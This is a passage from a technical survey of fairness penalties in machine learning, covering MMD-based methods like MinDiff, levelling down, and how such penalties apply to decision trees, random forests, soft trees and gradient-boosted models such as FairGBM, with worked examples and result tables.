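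That threshold may change after training. A clinic or university, for example, often has a fixed number of places and moves the threshold to fill them. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, applied several established fairness methods to the Adult data and varied the share of people selected. The demographic parity gap changed a lot with that share, so its size at the default threshold was a poor guide to its size at other thresholds. The study measured selection rates, not error rates, but an FPR gap depends on the threshold in the same way. MinDiff should be less vulnerable to such changes than methods that target one threshold, provided the score distributions also match closely among the few high scorers.

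Some researchers replace the penalty with a hard limit. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues repeat an earlier argument that a limit is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, whose effect depends on the dataset. But their limits apply to differences in loss, so the example with equal losses and unequal true positive rates would satisfy them. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) instead limits smooth, non-convex substitutes for the gap itself. These can approximate a step function more closely than a straight line, but they make the training problem harder to solve.

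*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) enforces the fairness limit when the model is in use as well as in training. A final layer adjusts each batch of predictions until they satisfy the limit, so the limit holds even if the model has memorised its training data. But one person's result then depends on who else is in the batch, and a limit on error rates would require the true labels, which aren't available when the model is in use.

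### Closing a gap by making more mistakes

A method can equalise error rates and still leave people worse off. In the worked example, two groups of 100 people have FPRs of 5% and 15%. The classifier could equalise them at 5%, 10% or 15%, wrongly flagging 10, 20 or 30 people in total. All three outcomes satisfy equal opportunity, and the penalty is zero in each if the score distributions match.

MinDiff does not favor lowering the worse-off group's errors over raising the better-off group's, because MMD pushes the two groups' scores in opposite directions with equal total force. Errors rose for the better-off group both in the adversarial experiment on census data, where women's false positive rate more than doubled, and in Google's policy classifier, where that group was Group 2.

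Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a cancer-screening system with lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Flagging more borderline Black patients catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the only way to close the rest of the gap is to flag fewer white patients, which leaves more of their cancers undetected and helps no Black patients.

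Accuracy targets encourage classifiers to reach equality partly by making one group worse off. A classifier is least sure about borderline cases, so changing those decisions reduces accuracy the least. The most accurate way to equalise two groups is therefore to change borderline cases in both, in opposite directions. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other's level would mean changing decisions the classifier is more confident about. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found gains for one group and losses for the other each time. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the recall gap by lowering average recall for every group. None of the published methods that Zietlow and colleagues analysed had used held-out data to determine error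 rates, so memorisation may have hidden these losses.

One reply is that the developer chooses the strength of the penalty, λ. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows that, for decision rules of the kind a lender might use, the solution moves gradually from the most profitable policy at λ = 0 toward exact equality as λ grows without limit. A developer can therefore stop before the better-off group loses much. This answers only part of the objection, because λ determines how much of the gap remains but doesn't directly control which group's error rate changes.

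The developer can also choose a different target. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose limiting the harmful error for each group separately. With an FPR limit of 8%, the classifier would have to improve for group 1, but group 0 could stay at 5%. The classifier would probably miss more violations as a result. Mittelstadt and colleagues also point out that researchers usually report only the gap, which conceals levelling down. Reporting both groups' error rates before and after training is easy and would let readers check for it.

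The objection is weaker when resources are fixed. Goethals and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, consider a clinic with a limited number of follow-up appointments. As long as recall is higher in one group, moving an appointment from that group to the other can raise the lower recall. Maximizing the worse-off group's recall therefore makes the two rates equal. Levelling down is harder to defend when the classifier could make fewer harmful mistakes about one group without making more about the other.

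In their experiments, enforcing equality often reduced precision (the share of selected people who really have label 1) only slightly. With separate thresholds, and averaged over selection rates from 1% to 100%, equal recall reduced precision by 0.9 points on both Adult and CelebA. Demographic parity reduced it by 2.5 points on Adult and 6.9 on CelebA. When they added noise to the disadvantaged group's features, the loss from equal recall grew faster than the loss from demographic parity. Equalising error rates therefore reduces precision most when a group's data is poor, which is also when better data would help most.

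### Benchmarks of stability and trade-offs

Researchers usually compare methods by training at many penalty weights and plotting accuracy against the fairness gap. Reporting only the best points hides the settings at which a method fails, so *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses two measures, one for how well a method covers the good trade-offs and another for the extent of its poor ones. A method can do well on the first measure but badly on the second. The correlation penalty in the Adult experiment behaved somewhat like this, matching MMD at small weights but ruining the classifier at large ones. The second measure matters most to developers who can do only a few training runs.

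The 2025 benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues tests hard limits on neural networks, using US Census data that can define up to 5.7 billion subgroups. Only three of the recent algorithms they reviewed could handle limits of the form "no more than δ" when these are estimated from random batches. None has a convergence guarantee under conditions general enough to cover neural networks. Replacing λ with a limit makes the goal clearer but doesn't yet guarantee that training will reach it.

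Kernel penalties did better in a large 2023 benchmark by Han and colleagues, where the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness of the methods tested. HSIC is closely related to MMD, and is proportional to MMD² when there are two groups of fixed size and a suitable kernel for group membership. However, HSIC penalises overall dependence between scores and groups, so it resembles MinDiff for demographic parity more than MinDiff for equal error rates.

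Han and colleagues also found that some popular datasets are poor tests of fairness. They trained ordinary classifiers on ten random splits of each. On the German credit data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the equalized-odds gap averaged 14 points with a standard deviation of 12, so a lucky split alone could make a method appear to halve the gap. The gaps on Adult and COMPAS were more consistent, but on Adult the gap in true positive rates between men and women still averaged 8 points with a standard deviation of 3. Researchers also prepare the data differently, and published accuracies on Adult differ by as much as 17 points.

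Direct comparisons on error rates are rarer. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of tweets written in two dialects of English. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets in the other, while the test data were balanced. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
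| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 40.2 points |
| Three adversaries | 74.5% | 30.6 points |
| Constrained training | 75.2% | 15.9 points |
| Reweighted examples | 76.2% | 14.7 points |
| Penalty on loss differences | 75.0% | 10.8 points |

The loss penalty reduced the gap most, despite being an imperfect substitute for error rates. Constrained training and reweighting had similar averages, but results varied more between runs with constrained training, with a spread of 4.9 points compared with 0.9 for reweighting. Every method raised test accuracy because the imbalance it corrected existed only in the training data. A developer whose live data have the same imbalance as the training data should expect a less favourable trade-off.

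## Which gradients the penalty needs and why trees lack them

The chain rule that links an adversary's loss to the predictor's parameters applies to MinDiff too. For a penalty P and a parameter θ:

∂P/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂P/∂sᵢ) × (∂sᵢ/∂θ)

The sum runs over the people whose scores the penalty compares. Any model that outputs scores has the first factor, the score gradient. But an ordinary decision tree has no useful parameter gradient, the second factor, for most of its parameters.

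### The score gradient is the same for every model

Computing MMD requires only the scores and each person's group. In the earlier four-person example, the gradients of MMD with respect to the scores ran from −1.07 to 1.07 at a kernel width of 0.5. They would be the same if the scores came from a random forest or a loan officer's guesses. Prost and colleagues note that gradient descent can minimise MMD, but they assume a model whose scores also have gradients with respect to its parameters.

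Trees do cause one complication, because everyone in the same leaf gets the same score. The Gaussian kernel is smooth when scores are tied, but the Laplace kernel and the Wasserstein distance can have a kink there, with different slopes on either side. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein penalty and takes the slope on the right. The paper shows that the gap between the two slopes shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

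### How backpropagation supplies the parameter gradient

In a logistic regression with one feature x, the score is s = σ(wx + b), where σ is the sigmoid function. Its slope with respect to the weight w is s(1 − s)x. For a person with a score of 0.4 and a feature value of 2, this slope is 0.4 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.48. If the score gradient is 0.84, this person contributes 0.84 × 0.48 ≈ 0.40 to the gradient for w.

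A neural network has several layers of weights, and backpropagation applies the chain rule to them one at a time. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, describes the procedure, which for a fairness penalty works like this:

1. The program computes the scores and stores the values in every layer.
2. It multiplies each person's score gradient by the slope of the final sigmoid, which gives the error signal for the last layer.
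3. For each weight in that layer, it multiplies the error signal by the stored value that the weight acts on. Summed over people, this is the gradient for the weight.
4. It passes the error signal back through the weights, multiplies it by the slope of the previous layer's activation function, and repeats step 3 there.

One backward pass yields the gradients for all the parameters because the program reuses the stored values. But each step of the pass multiplies by the slope of a function, so if that function is flat, the parameters that affect the result only through it get a gradient of zero.

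### How greedy splitting grows a tree

A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a borrower's debt exceeds 35% of income. Each test compares one feature with a number, called the split point here to distinguish it from the threshold that turns scores into decisions. Each series of tests ends in a leaf, and everyone in a leaf gets the same score, usually the share of its training examples that have label 1.

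CART, the most widely used algorithm for growing trees, chooses splits by impurity. If a share p of the people in a leaf have label 1, the Gini impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 when they all have the same label and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. CART tries every feature and split point, averages the impurity of the two sides weighted by size, and keeps the split with the lowest average. It then repeats the search within each side.

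The procedure is greedy because it never revises an earlier split. Marton illustrates the drawback with 20 invented Titanic passengers. CART splits first on age, which lowers the impurity from 0.455 to 0.375, while splitting on fare would hardly change it. The finished tree classifies 85% of the passengers correctly, but a tree of the same depth that splits first on fare gets all of them right.

### A one-split tree on six people

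Suppose a lender grows a tree with a single split to predict default (label 1) from debt.

| Person | Debt, % of income | Group | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 1 | 1 |

There are five ways to divide them. The penalty is the MMD² between the groups' scores among the four people with label 0, with a kernel width of 0.5.

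| Split point between | Score below | Score above | Average impurity | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.236 |
| 20% and 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 1.264 |
| 30% and 40% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.416 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.417 | 0.111 |
| 50% and 60% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.267 | 0 |

CART splits between 30% and 40%, say at 35%. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the tree flags persons 4, 5 and 6. Person 5 is a false positive, so the FPR is 0% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

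Moving the split point from 35% to 36% puts nobody in a different leaf, so no score changes and the derivative of the penalty is zero. When the split point crosses 40%, person 4 moves to the other leaf and the leaf scores jump from 0 and 0.67 to 0.25 and 0.5. The derivative doesn't exist at 40%, and it is zero again just past it.

A split between 50% and 60% would give everyone with label 0 the same score and bring both FPRs to 0%. The tree would still make only one mistake, which would now be to miss person 4. Gradient descent can't find this split from 35%. The score gradient for person 5 is 0.45, so the penalty would fall if this person's score fell. But the parameter gradient is zero, so the product of the two gradients is also zero.

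The choice of feature is discrete as well. If the lender also recorded age, the split would have to use either debt or age, so gradient descent could not shift it gradually from one to the other.

### What tuning the leaf values can repair

The leaf scores are continuous. If the split stays at 35%, person 5's score is the value of the upper leaf, so the parameter gradient for that value is 1. The gradient of the penalty with respect to a leaf value is the sum of the score gradients of the people in that leaf. This sum is 0.45 for the upper leaf and −0.45 for the lower one, so gradient descent would lower the upper value and raise the lower one.

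This narrows the gap, but persons 4 and 6, who do default, are also in the upper leaf, so their scores fall with person 5's. The penalty reaches zero only when both leaves have the same value, and then the tree gives everyone the same score. Tuning leaf values works better in a larger tree, where some leaves contain mostly wrongly flagged people from one group, but it can never give different scores to two people in the same leaf.

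Developers can also change a tree's leaves without gradients. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) describes an older method that relabels the leaves of a trained tree until the demographic parity gap falls to a chosen level.

### Why random forests are the clearest case

A random forest grows each tree on a random subset of the training examples and chooses features at random, as *FAIREDU* (2024) explains. The forest's score is the average of the trees' scores. The algorithm chooses each tree's splits to reduce impurity in that tree, and never adjusts one tree in response to another. No step minimises a loss on the averaged score, so a developer has no such loss to add the penalty to.

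Making each tree satisfy the penalty separately would not be enough. Suppose a forest has two trees, and each group has two people with label 0. In group 0, both trees give one person a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. In group 1, the trees disagree, and each person scores 1 in one tree and 0 in the other. Within each tree, the groups' score distributions match. But the forest's scores are 1 and 0 in group 0, and 0.5 and 0.5 in group 1. At a threshold of 0.6, the FPRs are 50% and 0%. (Equal average scores in every tree do guarantee equal average scores in the forest, but as before, equal averages don't guarantee equal error rates.)

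A developer could freeze a finished forest's splits and tune all its leaf values together by gradient descent. This would add a second training stage with its own loss. It could also run into the memorisation problem described earlier, because forests often have deep trees whose leaves each contain only a few training examples.

### Why MMD can't simply replace the impurity rule

CART can split one leaf without considering the others because a tree's total impurity is a sum over its leaves, and each term depends only on the people in that leaf. The penalty is not a sum of this kind, so making CART choose the split with the lowest penalty is not enough, even though it already evaluates every possible split.

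MMD has no such sum. Let v_l be the score in leaf l, and let d_l be the share of group 0's label-0 members who are in that leaf, minus the same share for group 1. Grouping people by leaf turns the MMD formula into:

MMD² = Σ_l Σ_m d_l d_m k(v_l, v_m)

In a tree with 20 leaves, the impurity has 20 terms and this double sum has 400. The effect of a split in one leaf depends on the scores in all the others. Suppose a leaf has a score of 0.4 and all the label-0 people in it belong to group 1. Lowering the leaf's score narrows the gap if the label-0 people in group 0 score about 0.1, but the same change widens the gap if later splits elsewhere raise their scores to 0.6.

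A program could still recompute the whole penalty for every candidate split, but this would take more computation. The result would depend on the order in which the branches grow, because later splits change the scores used to judge earlier ones. A tree also starts as a single leaf that gives everyone the same score, so its penalty is already zero and no first split can lower it. If the program accepted only splits that lower the penalty, it would never split. Adding the penalty to impurity with a heavy weight could still stop the tree from growing. *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025), which imposes a fairness condition at each node, reports degenerate trees under strict constraints.

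Other fairness measures fit trees better. The number of people wrongly flagged in each group is a sum over leaves, so an algorithm can add up the difference in false positive rates leaf by leaf. Demographic parity applies to the whole tree, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) similarly rewrites it as two constraints that can be divided among the branches. Researchers have also designed split rules that account for fairness, including one for random forests in *Fair Forests* (2017).

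### Three claims about differentiability

People often run together three claims about fairness penalties and trees.

- **Error rates are not differentiable in the scores.** This is true of every model, including neural networks, because decisions jump at the threshold. MinDiff avoids the problem by comparing score distributions. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, replace each false positive with a smooth function of the model's output.
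- **Trees are not differentiable in their parameters.** This is true of split points and split features in ordinary trees, whether single, in a forest or in a boosted model. It isn't true of leaf values.
- **The method can't be used on trees.** This depends on how the trees are trained. It holds for MinDiff and adversarial training in a standard random forest. It doesn't hold for gradient-boosted trees, because boosting fits each new tree to score gradients, which is how Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*, trained them against an adversary.

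Shilova and colleagues come close to merging all three. They write that discrete splits and shared leaf scores severely hinder gradient-based training on distances between distributions, but they then derive the score gradients and use them in boosting.

| Model | Useful gradient of error rates | Score gradient of MMD | Useful parameter gradients | Can training include MMD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
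| Neural network | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft decision tree | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random forest | No | Yes | Leaf values only | Not in standard training |
| Gradient-boosted trees | No | Yes | Leaf values only | Yes, through score gradients |

### Soft decision trees

A soft decision tree replaces each hard split with a gradual one. With split point c and temperature τ, a person with feature value x goes to the upper leaf with probability p = σ((x − c)/τ). The score is a weighted average of the two leaf values:

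s = p × v_above + (1 − p) × v_below

Every score now changes slightly when the split point moves. With c = 35, τ = 10 and the leaf values fixed at 0 and 0.67, the full chain rule for the lender's tree is:

| Person | Score | Score gradient | Parameter gradient for c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −1.15 | −0.0047 | 0.0054 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −1.59 | −0.0099 | 0.0158 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.00 | −0.0157 | −0.0314 |
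| 5 | 0.55 | 0.74 | −0.0099 | −0.0073 |

The products add up to −0.0175, so raising the split point lowers the penalty. Gradient descent on the penalty would raise it from 35% towards the region where a hard split equalised the FPRs.

Larger soft trees multiply the probabilities along each path and add up all the leaves' contributions. Each split usually compares a weighted combination of all features with a split point. Because the weights are continuous, gradient descent can also choose the features.

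These trees lack some advantages of ordinary trees. All 1,024 leaves of a ten-level tree can contribute to each person's score, whereas a hard tree of the same depth needs only ten tests to reach a single leaf. Marton adds that splits on combinations of features are harder to interpret, and that splits on single features often suit tabular data better.

Making the splits sharper doesn't solve this. At τ = 1, the parameter gradient for person 5 shrinks from −0.0099 to about −0.0000002. Training with soft splits and hardening them afterwards changes the scores. Person 3's would fall from 0.25 to 0 and person 5's would rise from 0.55 to 0.67, so the penalty would have acted on scores that the finished model doesn't use. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) identifies a related problem, that training suffers when the function that computes the output differs from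 the one that supplies the gradients.

Marton accepts this mismatch but tries to limit it. The method computes scores with hard, single-feature splits and uses the slopes of a smooth function only in the backward pass. A single tree took 35 seconds to train on average, while CART took less than one. With default settings, an ensemble of such trees, called GRANDE, averaged a macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight) of 0.793 over 19 datasets, while random forests averaged 0.762. On the Adult data, however, the random forest was slightly ahead, at 0.793 to 0.785. After tuning, GRANDE scored best on 10 of the 19 datasets against two popular boosting libraries and NODE, an ensemble of soft trees that came last overall. Gradient training therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but Marton didn't test a fairness penalty.

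Marton also describes a way to keep the hard trees and smooth their output instead. Bruch, Pfeifer and Guillame-Bert (2020) average a forest's output over copies of the input with random noise added. Because this average changes smoothly, it gives approximate gradients for the split points. They chose not to learn which feature each split uses.

In *Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests* (2023), Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues trained soft forests with a fairness penalty. At every split, they penalised the difference between the groups' average probabilities of going left. Each penalty term depends only on the parameters of its own split, which they found made training easier. On five datasets where examples arrived one at a time, their method had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness of those they compared.

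However, small differences at every split don't guarantee a small difference in the final scores. The researchers prove that the demographic parity gap is at most h × 2^h × ε for a tree with h levels, where ε limits the difference at each split. With four levels and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.64, which is too loose to be of much use, and the proof requires a stricter condition than the penalty imposes. The experiments targeted demographic parity. The researchers explain how to extend the method to equal opportunity and equalized odds, but a penalty on group averages could miss the same differences in error rates that the correlation penalty can miss.

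## Gradient-boosted trees as a partial exception

Boosting fits each new tree to the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's scores, so a developer can add a fairness penalty to the loss without needing gradients for the trees' split points. Boosted trees are a standard choice for the tables of customer and applicant data that banks and insurers use. Shilova and colleagues describe them as still highly competitive on such data, even against recent neural networks designed for tables. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used libraries for training them.

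### How boosting uses score gradients

A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small trees. The sum F, here called the raw output, can be any number, and the score is s = σ(F), where σ is the sigmoid function. Training works like this:

1. The model starts with the same raw output for everyone, chosen to match the overall share of people with label 1.
2. For each person, the program computes how the loss would change if their raw output rose slightly. For cross-entropy, this gradient is s − y, where y is the label.
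3. The program grows a small regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a class, to match the negatives of these gradients as closely as possible.
4. It adds a fraction of the tree's output, set by the learning rate, to F and returns to step 2.

Step 2 finds the direction in which each person's raw output should move, as if it could move freely. Step 3 then finds a tree that moves the outputs in roughly those directions. Neither step calculates how a score would change if a split point moved.

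Boosting also avoids the problem that kept CART from using MMD to judge splits one branch at a time, which is that MMD is not a sum over leaves. Boosting holds everyone's current score fixed while it computes the gradients. To a first approximation, adding a tree h then changes the penalty by Σ gᵢ h(xᵢ), where gᵢ is the penalty's gradient with respect to person i's score. The program can compute this sum leaf by leaf.

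### Adding the MMD penalty

With MMD in the loss, the gradient for person i is:

(sᵢ − yᵢ) + λ × sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) × ∂MMD²/∂sᵢ

The last factor is the score gradient derived earlier, and s(1 − s) is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope cancels in the first term because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score is (s − y)/(s(1 − s)). For equal opportunity, the second term is zero for everyone with label 1.

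In the lender's example, all six people start with a score of 1/3. The groups' scores match, so the penalty and its gradient are zero, and the first tree makes the ordinary split at a debt of 35% of income. Suppose this tree moves the scores to 0.10 below the split and 0.69 above it, so person 5 is again a false positive. With λ = 4 and a kernel width of 0.5, the second tree has these targets:

| Person | Group | Label | Score | s − y | Penalty term | Target |
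|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −1.19 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

The penalty moves the second tree's best split from between 50% and 60% to between 40% and 50%, so it changes the tree's structure as well as its leaf values. Adding the tree's full output lowers person 5's score from 0.69 to 0.59 and MMD² from 0.38 to 0.30. Without the penalty, the second tree would lower MMD² only to 0.37. Person 6, who does default, shares a leaf with person 5, so person 6's score falls too, and only later trees can separate the two.

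A penalty weight that works for a neural network will usually be far too small for boosted trees. Boosting libraries typically sum the primary loss over the training set, whereas MMD averages within each group, so one person's penalty gradient contains a factor of 2/n, where n is the number of people averaged in their group. With 10,000 people of label 0 in each group, that factor is 0.0002. To match a weight of 1 in a network that averages its primary loss, a boosted model needs a weight equal to the number of training examples.

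Boosting has an advantage for small groups because each round normally uses the whole training set, which avoids the noise of small batches. But comparing every pair of people in every round is slow, with up to 100 million pairs for 10,000 people. Rounding the scores into a few hundred bins would make the calculation fast.

### Second derivatives

XGBoost and LightGBM also use the second derivative of the loss with respect to each raw output, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. If G is the sum of the gradients in a leaf and H the sum of the second derivatives, the leaf's value is:

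−G / (H + η)

The constant η discourages large leaf values. For cross-entropy, each second derivative is s(1 − s), which is positive, so a leaf's value always has the opposite sign to its gradient.

The second derivative of the MMD penalty can be negative because the penalty adds some Gaussian kernels and subtracts others, and each kernel is a bell curve that bends downwards near its centre and upwards in its tails. For person 5 in the table, the second derivative is 0.21 from cross-entropy plus −0.51 from the penalty, or −0.30. If person 5 were alone in a leaf and η were zero, the leaf's value would be −1.19/−0.30, or about +4, so the tree would raise a score that both parts of the loss are meant to lower.

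XGBoost's *Advanced Usage of Custom Objectives* warns that the library clips negative second derivatives, which will probably produce a poor fit. The guide suggests replacing the true second derivative with a better-behaved approximation, such as an upper bound. For MMD, the simplest replacement is to keep only the cross-entropy part of the second derivative. Every leaf then moves in the direction given by its gradients, but the steps may be too large, so the learning rate needs to be low.

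XGBoost also requires a loss that is a sum of separate terms, one for each person. MMD depends on pairs of people, so it has second derivatives for pairs as well, which XGBoost does not accept. YDF, another boosting library, also excludes them, since its documentation specifies only the gradient and the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives as inputs.

Ignoring the pairs can make the model overshoot. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between two people's scores, 0.6 and 0.4, and the program can change the scores directly. For the higher score, the gradient is 0.4 and the second derivative is 2, so the step is −0.2. For the lower score, the step is +0.2. Either step alone would close the gap, but together they swap the scores and leave the gap just as large. With a learning rate of 0.1, each score moves by 0.02 and the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16. Ignoring the pairs is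 therefore an approximation that works when the steps are small.

### Kernel penalties in published boosting research

No published study appears to have trained boosted trees with MinDiff's Gaussian or Laplace MMD penalty. According to Shilova and colleagues, none of the earlier methods that build fairness into boosting directly minimises a distance between the groups' score distributions. *FairXGBoost* (2020), for example, adds a fairness penalty to XGBoost's loss, but they point out that it covers only demographic parity and requires the developer to identify the majority group beforehand.

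Particle physicists, however, used a measure closely related to MMD in boosted trees five years before MinDiff. In *New approaches for boosting to uniformity*, Rogozhnikov, Bukva and colleagues (2014) trained classifiers to separate signal, the particle decays they wanted to study, from background events. They wanted the classifier to accept the same share of events in every region of the data, such as every range of particle mass, so region corresponds to group membership.

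Their "flatness loss" covers events of one class. It compares the cumulative distribution of scores in each region with the overall one and integrates the squared difference. With two regions that contain shares w₀ and w₁ of the events, and cumulative distributions C₀ and C₁, the loss simplifies to:

w₀w₁ ∫ (C₀(s) − C₁(s))² ds = ½ w₀w₁ MMD²

Here MMD uses the kernel k(x, y) = −|x − y|. (*Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) draws a similar link between HSIC, the related kernel measure, and a standard distance-based measure of dependence.) Applied to background events, which have label 0, the flatness loss is thus a MinDiff penalty for equal opportunity with a different kernel. The researchers add that the method can equalise acceptance for signal, background or both. Equalising both corresponds to equalized odds.

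This kernel has no width to choose. The gradient for a score is proportional to the difference between the two cumulative distributions at that score, so it doesn't fade just because the other group's scores are far away. Rogozhnikov and colleagues first considered the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two distributions. They rejected it because events that score above the point of the largest gap get a gradient of zero, which makes boosting unstable.

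They tested the flatness loss on simulated decays from the LHCb experiment at CERN. Ordinary boosted trees accepted far fewer signal events in some regions than in others. With the flatness loss and a threshold that accepted half of all signal events, the acceptance rate was statistically consistent with being equal everywhere. Training took less than twice as long.

*Kernel Methods and their derivatives* (2020) uses the derivatives of HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence, to move data points directly, without any model, until two variables become as independent, or as dependent, as possible. In boosting, a tree must also be able to produce the movement.

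### Boosted trees against a neural adversary

Grari and colleagues replaced the neural predictor in adversarial training with boosted trees. In each round, the program computes the gradients of the primary loss and the adversary's loss with respect to each raw output. It subtracts λ times the adversary's gradient from the primary gradient and fits the next tree to the negative of the result. It then updates the adversary with one or more gradient steps on the new scores.

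A neural predictor can revise all its parameters at any time, whereas boosting never changes a finished tree and can only offset its mistakes with later ones. The researchers found that the adversary struggled to correct the bias of the early rounds if the trees learned too quickly. They therefore trained it first on the scores of an unpenalised boosted model, then gave it several steps per round. Boosting's fixed trees would also make it a poor adversary. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, which trains XGBoost against a logistic regression, explains that an adversary's input keeps changing and finished trees can't adapt to it.

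The table shows equalized odds results, averaged over ten random splits of each dataset. The groups are defined by sex in the Adult and credit card data, race in COMPAS, and age in the bank marketing data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversary | FPR gap, ordinary | FPR gap, adversary | FNR gap, ordinary | FNR gap, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.8% | 86.4% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
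| COMPAS | 69.1% | 66.2% | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Credit card default | 82.9% | 82.5% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Bank marketing | 90.8% | 90.3% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

COMPAS had the largest gaps and the largest loss of accuracy, 2.9 points. The method failed to reduce the FNR gap on the bank data, where only 11.7% of people have label 1. Grari and colleagues attribute this failure to the imbalance, and most of the rival methods they tested did no better. The strength of the adversary also mattered. When they replaced the neural network with a logistic regression, the FNR gap on COMPAS was still 12 points.

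The method doesn't set a limit on either error rate, and its penalty is only as good as the current adversary. The researchers chose λ and the other settings by grid search with five-fold cross-validation on each dataset, trying to bring both gaps below 3 points before comparing accuracy. Since they report averages without a measure of spread, the difference of 0.4 points on Adult may be partly noise. The gaps on COMPAS shrank too much for noise to be a likely explanation.

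### Limits on error rates in FairGBM

FairGBM, which Cruz and colleagues built on LightGBM, replaces the fixed penalty weight with a limit on the gap in error rates. For equal opportunity, each group's FPR must be within a tolerance ε of the highest group's. Every round has two parts:

1. The program adds a tree that lowers the primary loss plus a weighted gap in a smooth substitute for the FPR.
2. It measures the gap in the actual FPRs and adjusts the weight, which is called a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier rises while the gap exceeds ε and falls, though never below zero, when the gap is smaller.

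The substitute for a false positive is log(1 + e^F), which is the cross-entropy loss of a person with label 0. The first part of each round therefore penalises differences in average loss, but as the earlier example showed, groups with equal losses can have unequal error rates. The second part compensates by increasing the penalty's weight for as long as the real gap remains. This can't help if the group with more false positives has the lower average loss, because the smooth gap for the violated limit is then zero and increasing its weight has no effect.

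The penalty's gradient lowers the model's raw outputs for people with label 0 in the group with the higher average loss and raises them in the other group. Like MinDiff, FairGBM can therefore close a gap by levelling down.

The theoretical guarantee applies only to a randomised version of the model, which picks a random number of rounds for each applicant and uses just the trees built up to that point. Two identical applicants could therefore get different decisions. In the experiments, using all the trees for everyone gave similar results.

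Cruz and colleagues report fairness as a percentage, apparently the lower of the two groups' error rates divided by the higher. A difference in rates would be unlikely to produce the 36% in the table below, because the models there wrongly block only about 5% of applicants. They trained each main method with 100 random settings, chose models by a weighted average of performance and fairness on validation data, and measured them on separate test data. The procedure is sound, but the result depends on the weights.

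Their public test used ACSIncome, a dataset of 1.6 million people that is a modern counterpart to Adult. Label 1 is again the higher income, and the aim was equal FNRs for men and women. When models were selected with a weight of 0.75 on accuracy and 0.25 on fairness, FairGBM reached 99.3% fairness and 81.7% accuracy, while ordinary LightGBM reached 74.6% and 81.1%. This selection rule had favoured fairer but less accurate LightGBM models, so the result doesn't mean that the fairness limit improved accuracy. With a weight of 0.95 on accuracy, LightGBM was slightly more accurate, at 82.0% to 81.8%.

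FairGBM took 2.1 times as long to train as LightGBM. The strongest competing method on this dataset trains a series of ordinary models on reweighted examples. It reached 93.8% fairness at almost the same accuracy but took 21.7 times as long.

The second test used more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. Label 1 means fraud, so a false positive is an honest applicant whom the bank turns away. The bank allowed an overall FPR of at most 5%, and the researchers aimed for equal FPRs for applicants under 50 and those 50 or over. They trained on the first six months, selected models on the seventh and tested on the eighth. This is more realistic than a random split because fraudsters change their methods. Recall is the share of fraud the model caught.

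| Weight on recall in selection | LightGBM fairness | LightGBM recall | FairGBM fairness | FairGBM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 78.4% | 55.8% | 90.1% | 64.7% |
| 0.75 | 66.6% | 61.1% | 87.5% | 65.9% |
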